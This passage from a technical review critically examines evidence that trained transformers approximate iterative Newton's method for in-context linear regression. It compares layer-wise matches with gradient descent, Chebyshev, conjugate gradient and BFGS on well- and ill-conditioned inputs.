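The measure can at least show when the layers are not converging to a given solution. When Yan and colleagues replaced the reference with ridge regression for a different kernel, similarity to this new reference rose at first and then fell in the later layers, while similarity to the correct solution kept rising.

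The choice of which step counts to test also affects the result. In the heatmap for evenly spread inputs, Fu and colleagues test gradient descent at step 1 and then at every multiple of 50 up to 1,300. By similarity of errors, layers 4, 5 and 6 all match best at 50 steps, although their predictions differ. By induced weights, layer 3 scores 0.771 at one step and 0.772 at 50, so its best match is probably somewhere between the two. The gap from 1 to 50 covers more than half of the range on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out these steps hides the early part of the exponential curve and understates how well gradient descent can match the early layers. Fu and colleagues also find a straight line when they plot the matches with steps on a logarithmic scale, which is a better way to look for an exponential trend.

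A grid of step counts can also end too soon. On the ill-conditioned problems, it ends at 3,000 gradient steps, where the similarity between layer 12 and gradient descent is still rising slowly. The best-matching step of 3,000 is therefore only a lower bound.

The Newton grid has the opposite problem, since the reference seems to get worse at later iterations. On the ill-conditioned problems, similarity of errors with layer 12 falls from 0.988 at iteration 21 to 0.975 at iteration 23, and layers 7 to 11 show nearly the same drop. In exact arithmetic, Newton's method would only get closer to OLS. Rounding is the likely cause, because S has zero eigenvalues on every prompt with fewer than 20 examples, and rounding errors in the corresponding directions double at each iteration. An error of one part in ten million, doubled 23 times, grows to nearly the size of the quantity being computed. The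 induced-weight similarities stay flat over the same iterations, which fits this explanation, since one bad prompt length can distort a whole error vector but only one of 40 weight comparisons. The best match of 21 iterations in the last layers may therefore partly reflect where the reference starts to become inaccurate.

### Why the slope depends on Newton's starting matrix

The estimate of three iterations per layer depends on where Newton's method starts. Fu and colleagues start it from a multiple of S. Starting from a multiple of the identity would halve the slow first phase.

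Starting from M₀ = S/λmax², Newton's method takes about 2 log₂(1/ρ) iterations to recover a substantial part of the weight on an axis whose eigenvalue is a fraction ρ of the largest one. Starting from M₀ = I/λmax reduces this to about log₂(1/ρ).

The next table gives the number of steps each method needs to recover at least half of the weight on an axis. Gradient descent uses a step size of 1/λmax.

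| Eigenvalue relative to the largest | Newton from S/λmax² | Newton from I/λmax | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/64 | 12 | 6 | 45 |
| 1/512 | 18 | 9 | 355 |

A network that reaches the first row at layer 2, the second at layer 4 and the third at layer 6 would match three iterations per layer of Newton's method started from S. It would match one and a half per layer if the method started from the identity, and four and a half if it started from a multiple of S². Rescaling the starting matrix by a constant shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

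The factor of two applies while the method is still resolving small eigenvalues. Once it has recovered most of the weight on every axis, each iteration squares the remaining error from either start, and the two counts rise together.

For all three starting matrices, the matched number of Newton iterations grows linearly with depth, and the matched number of gradient descent steps grows exponentially. Both patterns arise because each layer lowers the smallest eigenvalue the network can handle by a roughly constant factor. Three iterations per layer from S correspond to a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. This factor is a better summary than "three Newton iterations per layer" because it doesn't depend on the starting matrix, and because that phrase can suggest that each layer contains three copies of the update.

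### Monotonic improvement and shared weights

The procedure treats each layer's prediction as an intermediate estimate, but the training loss depends only on the last layer's output, so training does not require earlier layers to form such estimates. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that in models that repeat their layers, the intermediate states evolve without explicit prediction targets if training supervises only the final iteration.

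A theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues shows that intermediate predictions need not improve with each layer. It concerns a restricted form of linear attention that leaves the inputs unchanged and updates only the labels and a running prediction. Each layer takes a gradient step rescaled by its own matrix A, and the prediction sits at a fixed place in the hidden state, so no readout has to be refitted. If, for every possible covariance of the inputs, the average error either falls at every layer or rises at every layer, then all layers must have the same matrix A.

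The proof considers inputs that vary along a single direction. Each layer multiplies the error in the estimated weight by 1 − γ, where γ is that layer's step size in this direction times the variance of the inputs. For positive γ, the squared error falls if γ is below 2 and rises if it is above 2. If two layers have different step sizes in some direction, one can choose the variance so that γ is below 2 for one layer and above 2 for the other, which makes the error fall at one layer and rise at the other.

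An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so its predictions after training will generally get worse at some layer on some inputs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because gradient descent with Chebyshev step sizes also makes large temporary errors, and the same step sizes lead to a better final answer.

A two-layer example shows this effect and how refitting the readout affects it. Every problem in the example has an S with eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the two Chebyshev step sizes are about 0.46 and 0.13. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the error from predicting zero, for weights and new inputs that vary equally in all directions.

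| After layer | Missing fraction, eigenvalue 9 | Missing fraction, eigenvalue 1 | Error with the fixed readout | Error with a refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −3.14 | 0.54 | 5.09 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0 |

With the fixed readout, the error rises fivefold after the first layer and then falls to 0.22 after the second. In this architecture, the only useful change a refitted readout can make is to multiply the running prediction by a constant. Multiplying by 0.26 after the first layer corrects most of the overshoot, which removes the rise in error. After the second layer, the prediction falls short by the same fraction on both axes, so multiplying by 1.89 gives the exact answer, which the two layers alone did not reach.

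The rescaling works perfectly here only because all the problems share the same S. When S varies from prompt to prompt, one constant can't correct every prompt, but it still removes the overshoot they have in common. A full transformer's hidden state has many more coordinates for the readout to combine.

Fu and colleagues' finding that predictions improve steadily across layers doesn't conflict with the theorem, because they use refitted readouts and a softmax model, and they average over prompts from one distribution instead of checking every covariance. But steady improvement under those conditions doesn't show that the layers repeat a common rule, or that the model itself uses the improving predictions.

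### Whether the model uses what the readout finds

A readout might create the trend by itself. Yan and colleagues tested this in their kernel regression models by replacing the trained network with a randomly initialised one, using either the readouts from the trained network or new ones fitted to the random network. In both cases, the similarity of weights stayed near zero at every layer and the error hardly changed from its value at the first layer, which shows that a linear readout cannot solve the regression problem without trained layers.

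They also replaced the fitted readouts with the trained model's own final readout at every layer. The error curve became noisier in the middle layers, but the predictions gradually approached those of the fitted readouts and agreed closely with them at the end. The trend in weight similarity remained. This is better evidence than refitting alone, since it suggests that the middle layers already store something like a prediction in the form that the last layer uses. The regression task differs from that of Fu and colleagues, though the architecture is similar.

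Even a reliable readout measures only how accessible a prediction is at a layer and does not identify which layers compute it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives this warning about the fixed and learned readouts it applies to language models. A layer might, for example, collect information about w that later layers turn into an estimate. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) analyses in-context regression this way, with layers that build up statistics about w and a best possible error that depends on how much uncertainty about w those statistics leave. Predictions decoded from successive layers of such a model could improve steadily even if no layer held the iterate of an optimisation method.

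Conversely, a network can run Newton's method without a readout detecting it. To prove that a transformer can implement the iteration, Fu and colleagues construct one whose middle layers refine M and apply it to the inputs. The labels stay in their own positions until the last five layers, which combine them with M to produce a prediction. A middle layer's hidden state at the new input's position therefore contains no information about the labels, so the best linear readout would predict zero. The layer-by-layer test would find no progress until the final layers. The trained model shows progress from layer 3 onwards, so it must organise the computation differently from the construction, even if it converges at the same rate.

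Only an intervention can show whether later layers depend on the intermediate estimates. For the pointer-following task, *Inside the Loop* first decodes the intermediate positions in the chain with linear probes. It then uses activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state to see how the output changes, and finds that the model does use the decoded states. The model learned to produce these states without supervision of the intermediate steps, so a loss on the final output alone can lead to step-by-step computation. The corresponding test for regression would copy a middle layer's state from one prompt into another with a different w. If the layers run an iterative method, the later ones should continue from the copied estimate and correct it at the rate the method predicts.

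## Layer-by-layer error on well-conditioned problems

The main evidence for Newton-like convergence comes from an experiment that Fu, Chen and colleagues first reported in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023, since retitled). They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer, using the training settings of Garg and colleagues. Each prompt contained up to 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, with inputs that varied equally in all directions.

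The input distribution has a condition number of 1, but the condition number of S is about 34 with 40 examples and typically in the thousands with 20. The experiment therefore mixes fairly easy problems with very hard ones, and the interpretation of a measurement depends on which kind it reflects.

### The error curve

Fu and colleagues fitted a readout to each layer and plotted the prediction error against depth. On prompts with more examples than dimensions, they describe the convergence as superlinear from layer 3 to layer 8 and slower after that. In the same plot, gradient descent with a fixed step size converges sublinearly.

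The first two layers hold no usable estimate of w. Their induced weights have almost zero cosine similarity with every iterate of Newton's method. A likely reason is that inputs and labels occupy separate positions in the prompt, so the model must combine each pair before it can do the regression.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the curve flattens in the last layers because the error is already very small, which leaves little pressure in training to reduce it further. A rough calculation supports this. The training loss averages over all prompt lengths, and even OLS has a total expected squared error of 190 on the lengths below 20. If the model's error at each of the 20 longest lengths equalled its error after 40 examples, those lengths would add only about 0.24 to the total, roughly 0.1 per cent, so removing their error entirely would hardly change the loss.

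The superlinear stretch covers only six layers, which give five ratios between successive errors. A first-order method can also speed up over so few steps. With κ = 34, Chebyshev iteration leaves at most 0.94, 0.80, 0.63, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.25 of the weight missing after one to six steps. Each step multiplies this bound by a smaller factor than the last, from 0.94 at the first step to 0.72 at the sixth. The factor then settles at 0.71, so the convergence is linear in the long run, but a plot of the first six steps would look superlinear. Distinguishing linear from superlinear convergence would take more steps at much smaller errors, and the transformer's accuracy levels off before it reaches them.

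### Which iterations the layers match

The next table gives the best-matching steps for layers 3 to 9, taken from Fu and colleagues' heatmaps. The number in brackets is the similarity of errors at that step. A range means that several steps tie to three decimal places.

| Layer | Iterative Newton | Gradient descent | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
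| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 200 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400–1,000 (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37–40 (0.994) |

The Newton column rises by almost exactly three iterations per layer. The gradient descent column rises from one step to many hundreds. Its matches at layers 4 to 6 are identical because of the gap in its grid. From layer 10 on, the Newton match stays at about 21.

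The similarity scores differ little between methods, in earlier layers as well as the last ones. Measured by induced weights, gradient descent is the closer match from layer 6 onwards (0.973 against 0.968 at layer 7). Conjugate gradient matches the errors at least as well as Newton's method at every layer in the table, so choosing by peak similarity would mean choosing conjugate gradient.

Fu and colleagues also report a wider gap in a summary table, where the transformer's similarity is 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent. The gap is probably wider there because the gradient descent run stopped early. In the heatmap, layer 12 has a similarity of 0.938 with 50 gradient steps and 0.961 with 100, so 0.957 would correspond to fewer than 100 steps.

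Their argument against gradient descent therefore has to depend on how quickly the number of steps grows from layer to layer, since two methods can make similar predictions on the way to OLS but get there at very different speeds.

### The counts mostly describe the shorter prompts

The match with 21 Newton iterations cannot hold for the longest prompts. At κ = 34, Newton's method started from S/λmax² has a weight error of at most 2.9 per cent after 12 iterations and less than one part in a million after 14. Garg and colleagues' transformer, which has the same architecture, still has a weight error of about 2.4 per cent after 40 examples. On these prompts, the whole network is therefore no more accurate than about 12 Newton iterations.

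The heatmap gives higher numbers because similarity of errors depends mostly on prompts with few examples. On prompts with about 20 examples, Newton's method needs 20 or more iterations to resolve the smallest eigenvalues of S. The later iterations in the table mainly change the predictions on those prompts. The figure of three iterations per layer therefore applies to a particular mixture of prompt lengths, and separate heatmaps for each length would probably show different slopes.

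Fu and colleagues compared the induced weights of a few layers at each number of in-context examples. Layer 3 resembles OLS when there are very few examples, but soon becomes most similar to Newton's method as more are added. Layer 12 is similar to OLS for almost every number of examples, but the similarity dips around 20, while its similarity to Newton's method does not. They attribute the dip to double descent, a peak in the error of least squares when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. However, that peak requires noise or some other mismatch between the data and the linear model, and this task has neither. A simpler explanation is that the transformer fails to resolve the smallest eigenvalues of S, as does Newton's method after a limited number of iterations. Gradient descent would fail in the same way if stopped early, so the dip is evidence of an unfinished iterative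 solution but does not favour Newton's method.

### How far tuned gradient steps would get

Gradient descent with one fixed step size is a weak baseline, because each layer of a trained stack can learn its own coefficients. Linear transformers seem to do something like this. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that each layer of a linear transformer maintains a weight vector for a linear regression problem. Under some restrictions, the resulting algorithm is a form of preconditioned gradient descent with momentum-like behaviour, meaning that each update also draws on earlier ones, as in Chebyshev iteration.

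A fairer baseline is therefore the best first-order method that uses one gradient per layer. The following table shows the largest fraction of the weight in any direction that each method has not recovered when κ = 34, the value for 40 examples.

| Steps | Gradient descent, best fixed step | Chebyshev iteration | Iterative Newton from S/λmax² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
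| 9 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.011 | below 10⁻¹² |

Tuning makes a large difference. After 12 steps, gradient descent with a fixed step size has recovered only about half of the weight in the worst direction, while Chebyshev iteration has recovered 97 per cent. Newton's method, started from S/λmax², is behind Chebyshev iteration until step 12, when it catches up.

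Chebyshev iteration's overall weight error after 12 steps can't exceed 3.1 per cent and would usually be smaller, because some directions have less than the worst-case error. The transformer's measured error is about 2.4 per cent. So one well-tuned gradient step per layer would be enough to explain the final accuracy on the longest prompts.

This calculation favours first-order methods, though. The first two layers show no progress, and ten steps would leave an error of up to 6.2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the coefficients suit every prompt, but the eigenvalues of S vary from prompt to prompt, and Chebyshev iteration performs badly outside the range it is tuned for. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 per cent above the assumed maximum, 12 steps multiply the error along that axis by about 30. Coefficients fixed during training would therefore need a safety margin, and a margin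 that doubled the range to κ = 68 would raise the worst-case error after 12 steps to 11 per cent. A full transformer might avoid this by adapting its coefficients to the prompt, since its attention weights depend on the inputs.

Prompts with 20 examples are a harder test for the first-order account. For large random matrices with at least as many examples as dimensions, the lowest average squared error that any combination of k gradients can reach is

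1 / (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ),

where r is the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions, and predicting zero gives an error of 1. The case k = 1 is easy to check. The best single step size leaves an error of 1 − (mean of λ)²/(mean of λ²), and for these matrices the mean of λ² is (1 + 1/r) times the squared mean of λ, which gives 1/(1 + r). The general formula follows from the orthogonal polynomials for the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues.

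With 40 examples, r is 2, and 12 gradients could reach an error of 0.00012, which is below the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues measured. With 20 examples, r is 1, and 12 gradients could reach only 1/13, or 0.077. Matching the measured error of 0.02 would take 49 gradients, or about four per layer. The formula is only approximate in 20 dimensions. A method that adapts its coefficients to each prompt can do better there, but probably not by enough to reach 0.02 with 12 gradients.

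The transformer appears to do more per layer than a single optimally tuned gradient step. The accuracy after 20 examples is better evidence for this than the error curve on longer prompts. But it doesn't show that the transformer uses a second-order method, because four gradient steps per layer could also explain it.

### Conjugate gradient and the quasi-Newton methods

Fu and colleagues respond to the idea of a faster first-order method with lower bounds from optimisation theory and further heatmaps. Their best reply is the heatmap for conjugate gradient, which computes its coefficients separately for each prompt. After k steps, conjugate gradient has the lowest squared error on the examples of any method that combines k gradients, so no learned sequence of step sizes could do better by that measure.

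The number of conjugate gradient steps that best matches each layer roughly doubles from layer to layer, from one at layer 3 to between 12 and 18 at layer 7. Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer converges substantially faster than conjugate gradient. The comparison supports the calculation for 20 examples, since a network that computes one gradient per layer could not have computed 12 by layer 7. However, the peak in similarity is fairly flat. Layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.964 with seven conjugate gradient steps and 0.982 at the best match, so the argument depends on a difference of 0.018.

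The step counts for layers 8 and 9 are less reliable. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient reaches the OLS solution within 20 steps on these problems, and its predictions then stop changing. In the heatmap, however, its similarity with layer 7 falls from 0.981 at step 20 to 0.974 at step 40, so its predictions were still changing. The cause may be rounding error on the nearly singular problems with around 20 examples. The matches of 24 to 40 steps therefore partly reflect this implementation, and a more accurate one would have reached the same point in fewer steps.

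The number of BFGS steps that best matches each layer rises linearly from layer 6 to layer 11, while L-BFGS converges more slowly than the transformer. Fu and colleagues consider the match with BFGS unsurprising because BFGS converges superlinearly. But the standard form of BFGS is equivalent to conjugate gradient on least squares, so the two should give the same curve. Different step lengths, a different starting matrix or rounding could explain why they differ. Until the cause is known, the linear match with BFGS adds little to the case for second-order convergence, and the contrast with conjugate gradient is hard to interpret.

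### One head, more layers and noisy labels

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attention head per layer instead of eight. Heads in the usual GPT-2 design split a layer's width between them, so this doesn't change the number of parameters. In the one-head model, the number of matching Newton steps still grows roughly linearly with the number of layers, while the number of matching gradient descent steps grows exponentially. They conclude that the results do not depend on the configuration.

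The one-head model's slope is lower, however. Its errors at layers 3 to 12 are most similar to those after about 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 11, 13, 17, 17 and 20 Newton iterations. A straight line through these points rises by about 2.2 iterations per layer, compared with 3.0 for the eight-head model between layers 3 and 9. The early layers advance by only about one iteration each, and they also resemble Newton's method less. At layer 3, the induced weights have a peak similarity of 0.590 with Newton's iterates, compared with 0.872 in the eight-head model.

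At layer 12, the two models are almost equally similar to Newton's method. The one-head model's similarity peaks at 0.992 when compared with about 20 Newton iterations, and the eight-head model's peaks at 0.994 with 21. The eight-head model reaches this level by layer 9 and changes little afterwards, while the one-head model uses all 12 layers.

How much a layer contributes therefore depends on what the architecture can do in one layer, and perhaps also on how many layers training can spread the computation across, so a layer doesn't always correspond to three Newton iterations. Each layer lowers the smallest eigenvalue the network can handle by a factor of about 2.8 in the eight-head model and about 2.2 in the one-head model. Neither factor has any special connection with Newton's method, and networks with other numbers of heads might well produce a continuous range of slopes.

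The one-head result also makes it less likely that the trained network uses the circuit in Fu and colleagues' proof. Their hand-built layer uses two heads with opposite signs to carry out one Newton iteration. A one-head layer can't implement that construction, yet each layer of the one-head model matches more than two iterations on average.

A deeper model could help separate the two influences on the slope. If a layer with eight heads always did the work of three iterations, a 24-layer model would also finish by about layer 9. If training instead spread the work over the available depth, the slope would be roughly half as steep. Fu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with eight heads and report that it too converges superlinearly, but don't discuss how its slope compares with the 12-layer model's.

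In their conference presentation, Fu and colleagues add that the transformer needs a hidden size proportional to the number of dimensions d. This requirement is weak evidence about which algorithm the transformer uses, because any method has to store inputs or weight vectors with d components. Newton's method would need d² numbers to store M at a single position, but their construction stores only the product of M with one input at each position.

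The noisy version of the task adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the labels. The best predictor is then ridge regression, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue of S, so Fu and colleagues ran Newton's method on this modified matrix. They again found superlinear convergence across layers and a linear match between layers and Newton iterations.

This is a mild test. The noise variance is 0.01, or 0.05 per cent of the label variance of about 20. The noiseless model's squared error after 40 examples is 0.06 per cent of the label variance. The experiment shows that the trend persists when the noise is about as large as the model's existing error. It can't show what would happen if noise changed the solution substantially.

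### A recurrent network as a control

The procedure for matching layers to iterations might produce a rising curve for any deep network that solves the task. To check this, Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer LSTM the same way as the transformer. An LSTM reads the prompt one item at a time and carries a limited-size memory from each item to the next. This LSTM had 5.3 million parameters and the transformer had 9.5 million, but making the LSTM larger did not substantially change the results.

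The LSTM also learned in-context regression, but with much higher error than the transformer. A readout fitted to its first layer did as well as the full ten-layer network. Depth and a refitted readout alone therefore do not produce the transformer's trend across layers.

The control also shows that comparing average errors can be misleading, because methods with similar errors can work differently. The LSTM's error is similar to that of five Newton iterations. Fu and colleagues gave each method 20 examples and then had it predict the label of one of them. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on earlier ones, while five Newton iterations did equally well on both.

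This preference for recent examples resembles online gradient descent, which updates the weights once on each example as it arrives. With the step size that Fu and colleagues used, each update fits the newest example exactly, which can undo some of what the method learned from previous ones. The LSTM's errors have a similarity of 0.954 with those of online gradient descent, higher than with those of Newton's method. The similarity between the transformer's errors and those of online gradient descent is only 0.806.

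Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from memory, since attention gives the transformer access to every example, while the LSTM has to compress the examples as it processes them. That would explain why the transformer can run a method that uses all the examples at every step. But Newton's method, full-batch gradient descent and conjugate gradient all do this, so the LSTM result doesn't help decide between them.

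### How the claim narrowed

Fu and colleagues made their claim more cautious between 2023 and 2024. In the abstract of the workshop version, *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, they wrote that transformers "learn to implement" higher-order methods, specifically an algorithm "very similar to" iterative Newton. In an early full version, they drew the same conclusion and presented their hand-built construction under the heading "Mechanistic Evidence", although a construction shows what a transformer can compute, not what it learns in training.

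A later version under the same title replaced "implement" with "approximate". Fu and colleagues then changed the title to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* for the 2024 conference paper. In its abstract, they refer to second-order methods in general and say that transformers share a similar convergence rate with iterative Newton. In the conclusion of the revised text, they also base their inference partly on theory, arguing that the measurements "combined with existing lower bounds" suggest that transformers use second-order information.

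They treat Vladymyrov and colleagues' result on GD++ as support for this broader claim, because a transformer running GD++ would still use second-order information. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves little of the original contrast between Newton's method and gradient descent.

Even the narrower title is somewhat stronger than the measurements support. A second-order rate describes how the error shrinks as it approaches zero, after Newton's slow start. At κ = 34, Newton's worst-case error falls from 41 per cent after ten iterations to 2.9 per cent after twelve and 0.08 per cent after thirteen. The transformer levels off at a weight error of about 2.4 per cent, just where the difference between linear and superlinear convergence would become unmistakable.

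## Layer-by-layer error on ill-conditioned problems

Raising the condition number separates first-order and second-order methods more clearly, because it multiplies the number of gradient descent steps but only adds to the number of Newton iterations. The table lists the steps needed to reach a weight error of 10⁻³ at two condition numbers. The condition number κ of S is about 34 for 40 evenly spread inputs and about 1,700 for 40 of the ill-conditioned inputs that Fu and colleagues used.

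| Method | κ = 34 | κ = 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed step | 118 | about 5,900 |
| Chebyshev iteration | 22 | 157 |
| Iterative Newton from S/λmax² | 13 | 25 |
| Iterative Newton from I/λmax | 8 | 14 |

Gradient descent needs 50 times as many steps, while Newton's method started from a multiple of S needs 12 more iterations. At three iterations per layer, those 12 would take four more layers, which isn't negligible for a small network.

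### Why the eigenvectors have to change

Fu and colleagues repeated their experiments with inputs whose covariance matrix had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1. They drew new random eigenvectors for every prompt, so the steep and flat directions changed each time.

Without this rotation, the model could learn the flat directions in training and store a correction in its weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that a single layer of linear attention does this when every training prompt has the same covariance Λ. The layer learns to multiply the gradient by approximately the inverse of Λ, so on long prompts one step almost solves the problem, however large κ is. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports a similar approximate solution in trained softmax attention with two heads. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan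 (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found that with a fixed covariance and very long prompts, extra layers of linear attention do not help.

A stored correction fails when the covariance changes. In the valley with eigenvalues 100 and 1, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of S lowers the condition number to 1. If the valley turns by 90 degrees, the same correction shrinks the gradient in the flat direction and leaves it unchanged in the steep one, which raises the condition number from 100 to 10,000.

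Fu and colleagues argue that when the eigenvectors are random, no fixed preconditioner (a fixed matrix that rescales the gradient) can work across prompts. Bordelon and colleagues support this argument with a proof that, in a simplified linear-attention model trained on randomly rotated covariances, the learned matrix stays a multiple of the identity, which amounts to plain gradient descent. A network could still compute a suitable matrix for each prompt, but Fu and colleagues note that this appears to be as hard as solving the regression itself.

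### The measured matches

The 12-layer transformer still improved from layer to layer on ill-conditioned problems. Fu and colleagues report that it closely matches the performance of 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for evenly spread inputs, whereas gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps to converge.

The next table gives the best-matching steps from their heatmaps, with the similarity at the best match in brackets.

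| Layer | Newton, by errors | Newton, by induced weights | Gradient descent, by errors | Gradient descent, by induced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (0.893) | 6 (0.838) | 100 (0.870) | 100 (0.829) |
| 5 | 9 (0.953) | 9–10 (0.920) | 200 (0.953) | 200 (0.916) |
| 6 | 13 (0.977) | 14 (0.932) | about 700 (0.978) | 500 (0.935) |
| 7 | 18 (0.982) | 17 (0.905) | 2,300 or more (0.984) | 1,400–1,800 (0.911) |
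| 8 | 19–21 (0.985) | 20 (0.931) | 2,500 or more (0.985) | 2,800 or more (0.934) |
| 12 | 20–21 (0.988) | 21–23 (0.935) | 3,000 (0.986) | 3,000 (0.933) |

On ill-conditioned problems, the number of Newton iterations that best matches the transformer's errors rises by 4.3 per layer between layers 4 and 7, compared with 3.0 on evenly spread inputs. Each layer therefore lowers the smallest eigenvalue the network can handle by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 2.8. If each layer performed a fixed number of Newton updates, the increase per layer would not depend on the data in this way.

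The number of gradient descent steps that best matches each layer grows roughly exponentially with depth until it nears the largest number tested, so the values for the late layers are only lower bounds. As before, the peak similarities do not favour either method, and at layer 12 the induced weights are almost equally similar to both, at about 0.93.

The induced weights at layer 7 resemble both methods less than those at layers 6 and 8 do. This dip does not appear when the inputs are evenly spread. At layer 7, the network may pass through a state that neither method would produce.

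Fu and colleagues also compared the layers with the quasi-Newton methods. The number of BFGS steps that matches each layer rises linearly from layer 4 to layer 11. L-BFGS again converges more slowly than the transformer but faster than gradient descent.

### How far the model solves the flat directions

The agreement on 21 iterations is only limited evidence, because Newton's method should need more iterations on the harder problems. When κ = 1,700, it still misses about 48 per cent of the weight on the flattest axis after 21 iterations, whereas when κ = 34 it has practically finished after 14. The same number of iterations therefore gives very different accuracy on the two kinds of long prompt.

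Similarity of errors does not show this difference because the metric depends mostly on the steep directions. Those directions remain partly undetermined until the prompt contains ten examples, and each contributes 100 times as much to the labels as a flat one. Prompts with fewer than ten examples account for about 94 per cent of the total expected squared error of OLS, by a random-matrix estimate. On these prompts, nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues of S come from the steep directions, so the problems are no worse conditioned than ordinary ten-dimensional ones.

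Prediction error has the same weakness. The flat directions supply only 10 of the 1,010 units of label variance, so a model that ignored them could still reach a normalised squared error of about 1 per cent. This probably also explains why gradient descent appears to converge after 2,000 steps, far fewer than the 5,900 in the first table.

Induced weights are a better test, since w varies equally in all directions. A solver that recovered only the steep directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.81 with OLS, averaged over the 40 prompt lengths. Layer 12 reaches 0.935 with the late Newton iterates, so it must recover a good part of the flat directions too. This is still lower than the 0.974 it reaches on evenly spread inputs.

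This rules out one plain gradient step per layer. Twelve steps with the best fixed step size recover less than 2 per cent of the weight on the flattest axis. In the heatmap, the induced weights of layer 12 have a similarity of only 0.274 with the weights after one gradient step and 0.787 with those after 100. The random eigenvectors also rule out one step per layer with a fixed preconditioner.

### Twelve steps tuned to two clusters

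Using new random eigenvectors for each prompt does not rule out learned step sizes. A step size scales the gradient equally in all directions, so it works equally well however the eigenvectors are oriented. The eigenvalues of the covariance stayed the same across prompts, so the network's weights could encode them.

With unlimited examples, S divided by the number of examples would have just two eigenvalues, 100 and 1. A gradient step of size 1/100 would remove all the error in the steep directions, and a step of size 1 would remove all the error in the flat ones, so a first-order method could solve every prompt in two layers.

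With 40 examples, sampling spreads the two eigenvalues of S into two clusters, one from about 5.4 to 75 and the other from about 1,000 to 9,000, so no single step size removes the error across a whole cluster. The table shows how one step changes the error at the edges of each cluster.

| Step size | Eigenvalue 5.4 | Eigenvalue 75 | Eigenvalue 1,000 | Eigenvalue 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5,000, suited to the steep cluster | × 0.999 | × 0.985 | × 0.8 | × −0.8 |
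| 1/40, suited to the flat cluster | × 0.87 | × −0.87 | × −24 | × −224 |

The small step makes almost no progress in the flat directions. The large step makes progress there, but it multiplies the error on the steepest axis by 224. With Chebyshev step sizes for the steep cluster, the error there eventually halves with each small step, so it takes nine small steps to undo one large step.

*Big-Step-Little-Step* (Kelner, Marsden and colleagues, 2021) turned this pattern of one large step followed by many small ones into a general method. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best first-order methods need a number of gradient evaluations proportional to the product of the square roots of the clusters' own condition numbers. Here those condition numbers are about 14 and 9, so the product of their square roots is about 11, compared with 41 for the square root of the overall condition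 number. The paper also shows that conjugate gradient achieves this rate on quadratic problems, while gradient descent with a constant step size does not. Vatsal Sharan worked on both this paper and the transformer experiment.

The logarithmic factors matter with only 12 layers. Potential theory, which Kelner and colleagues used for their lower bound, also gives the exact long-run rate for a particular pair of intervals. For these two clusters, the best schedule multiplies the worst-case error by about 0.93 per step and uses roughly one step in eight for the flat cluster. After 12 steps, at least 71 per cent of the weight is still missing on some axis, compared with 85 per cent for Chebyshev iteration over the whole range. Knowing the clusters reduces the steps needed to reach a weight error of 10⁻³ from 157 to about 104, which is still far more than the network's 12 layers.

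*Super-Acceleration with Cyclical Step-sizes* (2021) analyses momentum methods that alternate between two step sizes when the eigenvalues lie in two intervals of equal length. The advantage of these methods grows with the gap between the intervals relative to the whole range. This result doesn't readily help here, because the clusters are about 70 and 8,000 units long and the gap takes up only a tenth of the range.

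But the average error is much lower than the worst case. Suppose a network takes one step of size 1/40 and 11 Chebyshev steps suited to the steep cluster. With 40 examples, it leaves about 21 per cent of the squared weight error in the flat directions and less than 1 per cent in the steep ones. Its weight vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the OLS solution. Layer 12's average of 0.935 over all prompt lengths therefore can't rule out such a network on the longest prompts.

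The schedule fails on shorter prompts. With 20 examples, the steep cluster runs from about 170 to 5,800 and the flat one from almost zero to 40. A step suited to the flat cluster multiplies the error on the steepest axis by 290, and 11 small steps reduce that only to about 13 times the original error. A network restricted to 12 tuned steps would have to leave most of the flat directions unsolved at this length. Testing whether the transformer does better would require its induced weights at each prompt length on the ill-conditioned data, but Fu and colleagues report these only for evenly spread inputs.

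The transformer could also be using a first-order method with several gradient evaluations per layer. The accuracy on 20 evenly spread examples suggests four per layer, which would give 48 in total. With 40 ill-conditioned examples, 48 well-chosen steps could reduce the worst-case missing fraction to about 6 per cent.

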